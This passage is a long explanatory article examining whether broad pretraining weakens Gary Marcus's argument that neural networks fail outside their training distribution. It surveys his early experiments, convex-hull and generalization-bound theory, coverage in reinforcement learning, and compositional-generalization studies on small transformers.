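# Does broad pretraining weaken the argument that AI cannot handle situations it has never seen?

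## The argument and the terms needed to test it

In machine learning, generalization means performance on inputs that a system did not meet during training. Every useful system generalizes to some extent. A spam filter must sort messages written after it was trained, and a speech recognizer must handle new voices. People dispute how far this ability extends. According to one long-standing argument, neural networks (the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators) handle new inputs only when these resemble the training data, so they will fail in situations unlike those they were trained on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument since 1998. At that time, a network might learn from a thousand strings of digits. Developers now train language models on much of the public internet, and it is unclear how much of the old argument still applies.

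### Pretraining and the training distribution

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives an example and produces an output. The back-propagation algorithm then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error.

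For a language model, the right answers come from the text itself. The model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the passage reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, images or other data from many sources. For language models, the next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to favour whatever earned a good score. A finished chatbot has gone through both stages, so its success on a new task does not by itself show that pretraining was responsible.

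Training reduces the average error, so common material shapes the weights more than rare material. The term "training distribution" therefore covers both the kinds of examples a model trained on and how often each kind occurred. An input or task is out-of-distribution when its kind was absent, or almost absent, from the training data. Almost absent kinds count because a model has little chance of learning, for example, an obscure drainage technique from a single web page.

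Four more terms describe how models work after training. In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from the prompt, with no change to its weights. A zero-shot task is one that the model attempts without a worked example in the prompt, though its pretraining may have included thousands. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that many models write before their answer. A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Models need one to play games or do long jobs, and a capable model can fail because its harness is bad.

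### The argument and its first experiments

As a set of premises, the argument is short:

1. Neural networks generalize only within their training distribution.
2. The world keeps producing situations outside that distribution.
3. So neural networks will fail in those situations.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about the world seems easy to accept. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus illustrates it with a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer. The computer scientist Phil Koopman's explanation was that the system had not trained on pictures of such a thing, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus wants a machine to have a general rule against running into big things and to apply it to a trailer at any angle. The crash shows that such situations occur, but not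 how often, or whether a model with broader training would have recognized the trailer.

The claim about networks, which began as a claim about psychology, needs more support. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) set out to refute a school that explained human thought with neural networks alone, without mental rules or variables (such as the x in f(x) = x). He defined "outside the training data" precisely by describing each input as a list of yes-or-no features. An input lies inside the "training space" if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if they never appeared together. Otherwise, it lies outside. For example, after training on 101 and 011, the string 111 is new but lies inside the training space, because each position has held a 1 before.

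Marcus's *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), contains the smallest version of his main experiment. In the four training examples, the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 are each paired with an identical output. Given these examples and asked about 1111, people answer 1111, but the network generally output 1110. Read as binary numbers, the training examples are all even, and the network turned 15 into 14.

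In the 1998 version the strings had ten digits. When the network trained on all 1,024 of them, it learned to copy them all. When it trained only on even numbers, it failed on the odd ones, and Marcus could not cure this by changing the learning rate, the number of units or layers, or the order of the examples. The cause lies in the formula by which back-propagation adjusts a connection into an output unit:

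change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The change to each connection leaving an input unit is also a product, and one of its factors is that unit's activation. In training, the rightmost input digit is always 0, so its unit's activation is 0 and the connections leaving it keep their random starting weights. The rightmost output always has a target of 0, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the input. Neither formula contains the target or output of any other output unit, so learning to copy the other digits cannot teach the network to copy the last one. Marcus called this training independence.

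His point was that people generalize differently, not that 1110 is a mistake in any absolute sense. It fits the examples, since none of them ended in 1. But people told that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H readily turn S O C into C O S. In a 1999 experiment, he and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*. The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and they looked longer towards the loudspeaker when the pattern changed (*wo fe fe*) than when it stayed the same (*wo fe wo*).

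Marcus also anticipated the reply that his networks lacked experience. In one test, he first trained a network to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included, and then to reverse the string, using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, although it had already learned to copy numbers ending in 1. Another network, trained to predict words, learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" but could not complete "a blicket is a ...", even after extra training on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket".

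These early tests of pretraining had negative results, but the pretraining consisted of only one other task, or a handful of other sentences, in a very small network. The tests show that familiarity with an item in one task need not carry over to another. They did not examine what happens when a network learns thousands of tasks that share the same items. The derivation is also limited to networks that spread each variable over several units and adjust every connection separately. Marcus himself pointed out that a network with a single unit for each variable can copy any number. Today's language models have a different architecture, so for them the premise is a generalization from evidence, which further evidence could overturn.

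### From 2018 to 2026

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) extended the argument to the much larger networks of the 2010s. He distinguished interpolation (filling in between known examples) from extrapolation (going beyond them) and argued that networks could still only interpolate. His evidence included a system that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. He also cited a reading test in which the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent after researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each passage.

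The 2018 critique also widened the claim. In his earlier work, Marcus had counted new mixtures of familiar features as inside the training space and left open how well networks would handle them. In 2018 he cited experiments in which networks failed at compositional generalization, which means solving new combinations of parts that they had learned in other combinations. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) still described the ability of networks to generalize outside their training set as controversial.

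By 2025 the argument was aimed at language models. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus named it the "training distribution argument" and traced it in his own work to 1998. He was responding to a study by Apple researchers, who found that models of the day broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. One model solved fewer than 80 percent of attempts with seven discs and almost none with eight. Yet Marcus also noted that solutions to the puzzle are freely available on the web, and one of the Apple researchers told him that giving the models the algorithm had not helped. This makes the puzzle an odd example of a situation absent from training, because it and its solution had very probably appeared many times in the training data, but the models could not carry the solution through.

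In Leah Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus offered a formulation that fits such cases better. He said that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. A network may produce the right output for many even numbers without having the concept "even number".

In autumn 2026, Marcus responded to AI systems that were solving famous open problems. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that OpenAI's new system could be a real step toward artificial general intelligence, or could have "no generality whatsoever" beyond mathematics. Six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He gave much of the credit to months of human guidance, to the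 proof-checking program Lean, and to Lean's library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and he doubted that the approach would work in biology, business or robotics. These posts move the limit he sees on AI from the training examples, where he placed it in 1998, to the fields in which software can check an answer. This is a weaker claim about novelty, because it accepts that a system may solve a problem nobody has solved before, provided that software can check the answer.

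### Howard's version, and the trouble with "outside"

Jeremy Howard gave a more generous version of the argument in a podcast interview in March 2026. He helped to invent large language models in 2018 and has them type about 90 percent of his new code. He granted that the training distribution is enormous, that there are so many ways to interpolate within it that nobody yet knows the limits, and that models can be creative by combining what they have absorbed. But he denied that they can leave the distribution. He compared them to a curve fitted to points on a graph, which shoots off in some wild direction beyond the last point. In his own research, he said, a model goes from very clever to "worse than stupid" within one conversation, several times a day.

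Howard's main example was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, which Claude had written in the language Rust. Anthropic described it as built from scratch because the model had no access to existing compiler code while it worked. Howard replied that such code appeared throughout the training data, so writing it again in Rust was a kind of translation. Claude's compiler also repeated a design choice from a well-known compiler. The creator of that earlier compiler now regards the choice as an error, and according to Howard, no other compiler shares it. This is decent evidence that the model drew on that particular source, but weaker evidence about what a model can do when no such source exists.

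Critics of this picture answer that "inside" and "outside" lose their meaning when an input has many dimensions. On a graph with one horizontal axis, anyone can see where the data stop. A paragraph or a photograph has thousands of features, and a new one will be ordinary in most respects and unusual in a few. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each of which falls in the familiar range 99 percent of the time. Then only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of inputs are familiar in every respect. With 1,000 features the share is about 0.004 percent. Almost everything a model meets would then be partly outside, including the many things it handles well. (A related result concerns the convex hull, the smallest bulge-free region that encloses all the training examples: in high dimensions, nearly every new input falls outside it.)

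Howard's wide reading also makes it unclear what falls outside the distribution, since it includes everything people have written and everything one could make by recombining it. After any failure, one can say that the model must have left its distribution, but that explains the failure only if one can predict beforehand which tasks will fail. Howard's daily experience is good evidence that sudden failures happen, but he infers their cause. A model might fail in the same way because it lacks background about his project that he could have put in the prompt.

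### Two ways in which broad pretraining could help

Broad pretraining might only reduce the number of situations a model has never seen. A model trained on accident reports, repair manuals and chemistry textbooks will encounter fewer unfamiliar situations than one trained only on textbooks. If this is all that happens, the premise that networks generalize only within their training distribution still holds. Failures become rarer and are concentrated where training data are sparse. Marcus acknowledged this possibility in 2018, writing that there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning in a world with infinite data and computing power. He doubted that broadening the training examples would be enough for language, where the range of possible sentences is unlimited.

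The other possibility, which would matter more, is that pretraining teaches parts that a model can reuse. Suppose requests to a cooking assistant vary in three respects (the dish, the guest's diet and the equipment), each with 1,000 possible values. That makes a billion different requests, more than any training set will cover. But there are only 3,000 values to learn, plus a way to combine them. A model that learned those could answer requests unlike any in its training data, and the premise about networks would be false as people usually understand it.

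If broad pretraining helps only by widening coverage, success should depend on how often similar examples occurred in training, and a rare combination of common parts should be hard. If models learn reusable parts, that combination should be fairly easy, but a part missing from training should still cause trouble. A model that handles new combinations well would contradict Marcus's 2018 version of the argument, but not the 1998 definition or Howard's version, because both count new combinations of familiar parts as within the range of training.

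### Three kinds of failure

People often say "it was not in the training data" to explain failures that have quite different causes. Suppose a cook asks a model whether a freekeh salad is safe for a guest with coeliac disease, who must avoid gluten. Freekeh is a kind of wheat, which contains gluten, so the answer is no.

The model may say yes because it never learned what freekeh is. This is a coverage gap, meaning that the needed fact, concept or skill was missing from training or too rare in it. More data or a sentence in the prompt would close the gap.

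Now suppose the cook tells the model that freekeh is wheat. The model still approves the salad, even though it answers correctly when asked whether wheat contains gluten. This is a reasoning gap, a failure to combine or apply knowledge the model has or has just been given, so another article about freekeh is unlikely to help.

Or the model may get the question right on most days and wrong on others. The difference between solving a task at least once and solving it every time is a reliability gap, and it grows with the length of the job. If the model judges each dish correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will judge a menu of twenty dishes without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, report a similar problem. Models that reason in steps did clearly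 better on simple problems than those that do not, but their scores still fluctuated strongly between versions of a problem with the same structure and difficulty. A missing concept is unlikely to explain this, because every version requires the same concepts.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In 2023 Marcus discussed an experiment by Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues on facts of the form "A is B". Models that had memorized in training that Tom Cruise's parent is Mary Lee Pfeiffer could not say whose parent Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, but they could when the prompt included the fact. Marcus saw this as the old failure to grasp a relation in general. By the definitions above, it is a narrow reasoning gap in the use of facts stored in the weights, because the models had the fact and could reverse it when it was in the prompt. Experimenters can separate such cases from plain ignorance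 by supplying the missing fact in the prompt, provided that they also check what the model does without it.

### What "never seen" can mean

The phrase covers at least five situations:

- The exact input is new. This is true of almost any long question that a user types, and on its own it is a very low bar.
- The combination is new. The training data contained freekeh, coeliac disease and camping stoves, but never all three in one question.
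- The concept is new. A company launches an ingredient after the model's training ends, and no text about it existed before.
- The task is new. Training contained nothing of the kind, as when a player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things.
- Nobody has solved the problem. One example is the question in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, that Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime, until OpenAI solved it.

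These are not ordered from easy to hard. A question about an ingredient introduced last week may be trivial for anyone who has read the packet but hopeless for a model that has not. The answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics is new to everyone, but most of what a solver needs may not be new. The problem may involve only textbook concepts, and pretraining data contain many thousands of examples of proving theorems.

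## What mathematical theory permits and forbids

### New inputs and the convex hull

The simplest way to define "outside the training data" mathematically is geometric. A training example written as a list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. (A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers.) The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a filled triangle. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) called predictions about points in the hull interpolation and all others extrapolation. They argued that above about 100 dimensions, practically every new input requires extrapolation.

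A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than all the training points in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. Random points in such a space also tend to lie near the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 0.9^100 of the volume, or about 0.003 percent, is more than a tenth of the radius from the surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) already contained this argument in an appendix.

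The number of examples needed to fill the space grows exponentially. For points spread evenly through a ball, Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull goes to zero, as d grows, if the training set has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion, and at d = 200 it is about 6 × 10^27. (The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so these figures are only a guide.)

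Image classifiers do well on test images that nearly all lie outside the hull, so being outside it does not by itself make a network fail. If "networks generalize only within their training distribution" refers to the hull, it is false. But these test images came from the same collections as the training images and show familiar things, and nobody who makes the training distribution argument expects networks to fail on them. Marcus's 1998 definition also counts more inputs as inside the training space than the hull does. When features are yes-or-no, every possible input is a corner of a cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others. The string 111 is therefore outside the hull of 101 and 011, although Marcus counted it as inside the training space.

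But a network bases its decision on a learned representation, a list of numbers that its layers compute from the pixels, and new images might fall inside the hull in that representation. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. The network's representation has 512 numbers, and they kept a few chosen at random. With 10 numbers, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30.

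Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but disputed the choice of space. On a map, a town halfway along a curved coast road lies off the straight line between the towns at either end, so it is outside their hull, but measured along the road it is between them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last layer before the decision to 8, or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. However, compression can mislead. When Balestriero and colleagues used standard methods to draw the corners of a many-dimensional cube on a flat page, some corners appeared to lie among the others, which cannot happen in the original space.

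Whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data thus depends on the coordinates one picks. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a test image's distance from the training images predicted whether a network would classify it correctly better than its position relative to the hull did. Closer images were more likely to be classified correctly, and this pattern was stronger in better networks. For small image classifiers, this supports Marcus's picture. But training partly determines which inputs are close together in a learned representation. An overturned trailer looks unlike anything on a normal road, yet a network that represents it as similar to other large obstacles may still brake. Broad pretraining could help by teaching such similarities, and the geometry does not rule this out.

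### A ceiling on test error

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, compared training and test cases by their probabilities instead of their positions. Their theorem applies to any measure of error (a loss) that runs from 0 to some maximum B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here the training error is the average loss on n training examples, and the test error is the expected loss on cases from the test distribution. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of possible cases. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and never exceeds 1. The last term allows for an unlucky draw of training examples. With B = 1, a million examples and δ = 0.05, it is about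 0.001.

Suppose a cooking assistant gets 1 percent of its training questions wrong. In use, 95 percent of questions come from the training distribution and 5 percent concern ingredients that training never mentioned. The total variation distance between training and use is then 0.05, and the theorem limits the error rate in use to about 11 percent. This bound is loose, since an assistant that got every question about an unfamiliar ingredient wrong would still have an error rate of only about 6 percent.

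The theorem is least informative about entirely new cases, which are the ones that matter most to the argument about novelty. If training and test cases do not overlap at all, the set of all training cases has probability 1 in training and 0 in testing, so TV is 1. The ceiling is then at least 2B, although the loss cannot exceed B. Because the loss is never negative, a sharper proof could replace 2B with B, but the ceiling would still be no lower than the worst possible error. Total variation distance also takes no account of how similar the training and test cases are, so it is 1 both for training on even numbers and testing on odd ones and for training on cookery and testing on chess.

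An upper bound on a model's error also cannot show that the model will fail, because the actual error may be much smaller. Marcus's network, which failed on odd numbers, and a program that copies every number perfectly both satisfy the inequality. Proving failure would require a lower bound on the error.

Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem in which the chance of success falls exponentially as a task becomes more novel. But its proof assumes that every new symbol, operation or combination multiplies that chance by a factor below 1, and the two sides dispute whether new combinations of familiar operations lower it at all. The paper's evidence for failure therefore comes from its experiments, mostly with small models trained from scratch.

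Another problem is that the term for unlucky draws comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a predictor chosen before the data are drawn, whereas training chooses the predictor to fit those data. A program that memorized its training examples and guessed at random on everything else would have zero training error, so the formula would wrongly imply good results on new cases, even if the training and test distributions were identical. A valid bound has to account for how many different rules the learner could have chosen.

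### Coverage and what later training can find

Neither the hull nor total variation distance measures how likely a particular model is to produce a good answer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and uses something like a proof checker to pick the best. If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of N independent answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 63 percent. If p is one in a billion, a thousand attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct answer.

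Coverage, loosely, is the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. The exact definition, the coverage profile, compares the model with a source of answers, such as the distribution of its pretraining text:

Cov_N = the probability that (source's probability of the answer) / (model's probability of the answer) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of answers, drawn from the source for random prompts, that the model makes at least N times less likely than the source does. A smaller value is better. For instance, if the source gives a proof with probability 0.2 and the model gives it with probability 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000, so the proof counts as missed at N = 1,000 but not at N = 5,000.

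Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is enough for best-of-N to work well. If Cov_M is small, best-of-N with a modest multiple of M attempts will do nearly as well as the source. Good coverage is also necessary, in the sense that for any model there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N. They showed that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, even for long answers whose exact probabilities the model gets badly wrong.

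However, lower average error does not guarantee better coverage. In one experiment, a small model was trained on path-finding puzzles from two classes that it could not tell apart. The classes were mixed nine to one, and their solutions followed opposite rules. The model's average error fell throughout training, but its coverage was best partway through and then worsened as it stopped covering the rarer class.

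Reinforcement learning depends on coverage too. If a model earns a reward only for a correct final answer and never happens to produce one, all its attempts score zero and training has nothing to reinforce. In a test in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models earned a reward for producing a particular quotation, and those with almost no initial chance of producing it never learned to. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning improves results when a model has few attempts, but the original pretrained model often catches up when it has many. On this view, later training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers that pretraining had already made possible.

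*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides evidence against a strict version of this view. In its experiments, the ordinary solutions to the hardest problems tended not to fit into the 256 tokens allowed. The pretrained model could practically never find a complete solution, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably found one within 16. Learning in stages could produce this result. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is then one in ten billion. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, that chance becomes 35 percent. Coverage of the individual steps may therefore be enough, as long as easier problems reward them. Chen and colleagues themselves leave open what the minimal conditions for reinforcement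 learning are.

A model can cover an answer that never appeared in its training data. Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining distribution covers the tasks of interest, and see little hope of good coverage otherwise. But a distribution can give some probability to texts nobody has written yet. A model that has learned reusable parts could make a new combination of them fairly likely, while one that had only stored examples would not. The coverage profile measures the resulting probability, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

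### How seeing more can teach the wrong rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, begin with a standard bound that does allow for the learner's choice of rule. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n of its training examples, and the true rule takes k bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases from the same distribution ≤ (k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

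With k = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.7 percent. Making the learner more flexible raises this bound only slightly. In the bound's simplest version, giving the learner a million times as many rules to choose from adds only about 20 bits.

The guarantee covers only the training distribution, because two rules can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere. Suppose a model must recognize strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, and training covers every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits the training data perfectly and may be shorter than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues use "shortcut" for a rule that fits the training data and is simpler than the intended one.

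Yang and colleagues studied how shortcuts arise when a model calculates something like add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. A standard chain-of-thought model reads everything written so far. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it and passes back only the answer. The standard model therefore sees more of the working, but not more training data. It can represent the same procedure as the recursive model with little added complexity, but the full text also contains other patterns it could use, such as an earlier number that happens to equal the final answer. Yang and colleagues proved that if the standard model finds a rule shorter than any that uses the subproblem alone, it must fail on at least one subproblem it handled correctly in training when the surrounding text changes. This failure is not a gap in training coverage, because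 more facts about that subproblem would not help.

In their experiments, both kinds of model were nearly perfect on calculations up to the training length. On calculations one and a half to two times as long, the standard model scored 14.2 percent and the recursive one 99.6 percent. To find out what the standard model had learned, the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data by making a number deep in the working always equal the answer. When they broke this link, the standard model's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 percent, and in 92.7 percent of cases it gave the planted number. The recursive model, which had no access to that number while finishing the calculation, scored 87.3 percent. These were small models, and the designers knew in advance which information each subproblem needed, guidance that a model processing ordinary text does not have.

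More varied training can remove a shortcut. As the training strings get longer, the list of accepted strings grows, but the counting rule stays the same length and eventually becomes shorter than the list. Variety helps only if it breaks the misleading pattern, though, and a pattern could hold across a huge body of text and still fail in a new situation. Real networks also prefer short rules only roughly. A bound on average error within the training distribution cannot show whether a network has picked the rule that extends to new cases, because the rival rules make the same predictions within that distribution. Experimenters have to test the network on cases where the rules make different predictions.

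## Small models trained from scratch: what they can recombine, and how varied the training must be

When a chatbot solves a problem that looks new, its training data may have contained the same problem in other words. Developers rarely publish these data, and nobody could read them all. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a network from random weights on examples they wrote themselves. They then know which parts and combinations the training data included, and they can vary one property of the data, such as the number of different tasks, while keeping the rest fixed. But the tasks are artificial and the networks mostly small, so the results may not apply to models trained on the internet.

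### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao and colleagues, who also proposed the total-variation bound, built an artificial world called DataAlchemy. Its texts are short strings of letters, and its main experiments use two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem gives a string and two operations, and the model must write the intermediate string before its answer. For "APPL, rotate, shift", the correct response is NCCY, then CCYN.

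The researchers trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. Two operations form only four ordered pairs, so to test new combinations, they trained a model on three pairs and tested it on the fourth, such as rotating twice. The model got the whole response right on 100 percent of problems with familiar pairs, but on only 0.01 percent of problems with the new pair. The score was 0 percent when training had left out one or both operations.

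The score of zero on missing operations is weak evidence about neural networks in general. The problems named each operation only by an arbitrary label, so by design nothing in training showed what the missing label meant, and a person could not have guessed it either.

The 0.01 percent is more informative, because the model had been trained on both operations. When asked to rotate twice, it always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave a wrong answer. In its training data, a shift had followed every initial rotation, and according to Zhao and colleagues the model copied that pattern. Rotating APPL twice gives APPL, whereas rotating and then shifting gives CCYN. "After a rotation, always shift" is a shortcut of the kind that Yang and colleagues studied, and it lets the model ignore the second label. A model that used only the intermediate string and the second label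 could have answered correctly, because its training included rotation as the second step in the pair "shift, rotate".

Models also had trouble with operations in a new order. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, and a model trained only on "rotate, shift" answered every "shift, rotate" problem correctly. But its intermediate strings were always those for "rotate, shift". Zhao and colleagues then replaced rotation with reversal, for which order matters. A model trained on one order scored 0 on the other, for both steps and answers. Models trained on three of the four pairs of operations got between 7 and 9 percent of responses to the fourth completely right.

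Models trained on four-letter strings also scored 0 on strings of three or five letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to reach four. They did better on new lengths when the researchers packed the training text so that its effective length varied.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, fixed the failures on unseen operations and pairs. The model quickly learned to handle the new cases when they made up about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples. This supports the view that the model needed some coverage of the new case, but it also suggests that the amount can be tiny, and a collection as large as the internet contains at least a trace of a great many combinations.

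With DataAlchemy's two operations, a model can learn three pairs as three separate procedures, and it gains little by learning the general rule "carry out the first instruction, then the second". With 100 operations there would be 10,000 pairs, and the general rule would be far simpler than a separate procedure for each. DataAlchemy shows that a transformer may miss the general rule when its training does little to favor it, but not what happens when the training has thousands of parts.

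Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two broadly pretrained models. On the new pair, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 8.52 percent and Qwen3 with 14 billion scored 0.01 percent. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, both scored 0 on problems with just one. So broad pretraining did not stop narrow fine-tuning from producing a narrow skill. However, the arbitrary labels gave the models little chance to use what they already knew. Many texts on the internet explain rotation by 13 letters, but nothing in the problems showed that a label referred to it.

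### Six functions and two ways of training

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on some chains built from six string functions and tested them on other chains. One function moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, and the others sort the letters, keep only the vowels, keep only the most frequent letter, remove repeated letters, or join two strings. Some models learned from final answers alone, while the step-by-step models also learned from the string that each function produced.

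Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models that see only final answers can handle new chains. Pruthi and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to composition equivalence. Two chains F and G are equivalent on a set of inputs S if

F(x) = G(x) for every x in S

Take the chains "keep the vowels, find the most frequent letter, sort" and "find the most frequent letter, sort, keep the vowels". For "banana", both give "a". For "pepper", the first gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is p. The chains are therefore equivalent on strings whose most frequent letter is a vowel, and a model that has learned one of them can answer those cases of the other without recombining anything. The degree of overlap between a training set and a test set is

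shared equivalence = (test chains equivalent to some training chain) / (all test chains)

If 4 of 10 test chains have an equivalent in training, this is 0.4.

To find equivalent chains, the researchers ran every pair of chains on 1,000 random strings and linked the two if their results matched on at least 1 percent of the strings. They treated all chains connected by such links as one class. The models trained on final answers scored 70 percent when every test chain belonged to a class that also occurred in training, and 4 percent when none did.

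The definition of a match made a large difference. When two chains counted as a match only if they agreed on at least 95 percent of strings, models scored 84 percent on test chains that had no match in training by that definition. Anyone who removes only near-duplicates from a test could therefore mistake partial overlap for an ability to recombine.

Pruthi and colleagues also built a version with no equivalent chains, in which each of the six functions replaces letters according to its own random table. The models trained on final answers scored 0 on new chains of two to six functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Training on more chains does not necessarily help if the training data never shows what each function does. A model trained on the intermediate strings can learn each function separately and apply it to the latest string.

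These step-by-step models succeeded where DataAlchemy's failed, although both wrote out their steps. Six functions form 36 ordered pairs, and training included about 80 percent of them. On average, each function had therefore followed nearly five of the six functions in training, whereas in DataAlchemy rotation as the second step had followed only a shift. The studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it fits the idea that training on only two operations is not varied enough to make a model learn the general rule.

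Even step-by-step models had trouble when functions turned up in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues call this a shift in module coverage, a module being one of the functions. For each position in the chain, they compare how often each function f occurs there in training and in testing:

shift at one position = sum over f of P_test(f) × ln(P_test(f) / P_train(f))

They average this over all positions, and calculate the same quantity for pairs of neighbouring functions. Suppose sorting comes first in 90 percent of two-function training chains and finding the most frequent letter comes first in the other 10 percent, but these shares are reversed in the test. The shift at the first position is 0.1 × ln(1/9) + 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If nothing changes at the second position, the average is 0.88. The shift is infinite if a function appears in the test in a position it never occupied in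 training.

Accuracy fell steadily as the position shift grew, both for models trained on steps and for models trained only on answers. It fell faster when the data contained equivalent chains, which encourage shortcuts. Models trained on steps with chains of one length did well only on chains of similar length, largely because changing the length also changed where the functions tended to appear.

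The researchers then looked for the same effect in a pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The model had to predict the output of short programs from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The benchmark contains several differently written programs for the same job, so the researchers could fine-tune the model on some versions and test it on others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially when the data included other versions of the test programs, but barely raised it otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just recognizing names. Accuracy on a few functions improved even without other versions in the data, perhaps because the data contained similar programs under different names.

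This experiment measures what fine-tuning added, not how much the model had already learned about programs in pretraining. The researchers also could not control the length or structure of real programs. They argue that a combination is new only if it produces a result that no combination in the training data would. This point applies to any model trained on the internet, which contains many ways to reach the same result. Such a model may answer an unusual question because it has learned an equivalent one. The answer is useful to the person asking, but it is weak evidence that the model can recombine parts.

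### The number of tasks and their spread

Experiments with vocabularies of different sizes show how much variety can matter. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot model learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training each time on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded on 85.1 percent of the commands it had not trained on. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded on 29 percent, although it still did well on the commands it had trained on. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so the drop could be due to less variety, less practice or both.

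Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did separate the number of tasks from the amount of data. Each of their tasks was a hidden rule of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The prompt contained up to 16 input-output pairs, and the transformer had to predict the next output. Each task had its own value of w. The researchers varied the number of pretraining tasks and then tested the transformer on new tasks.

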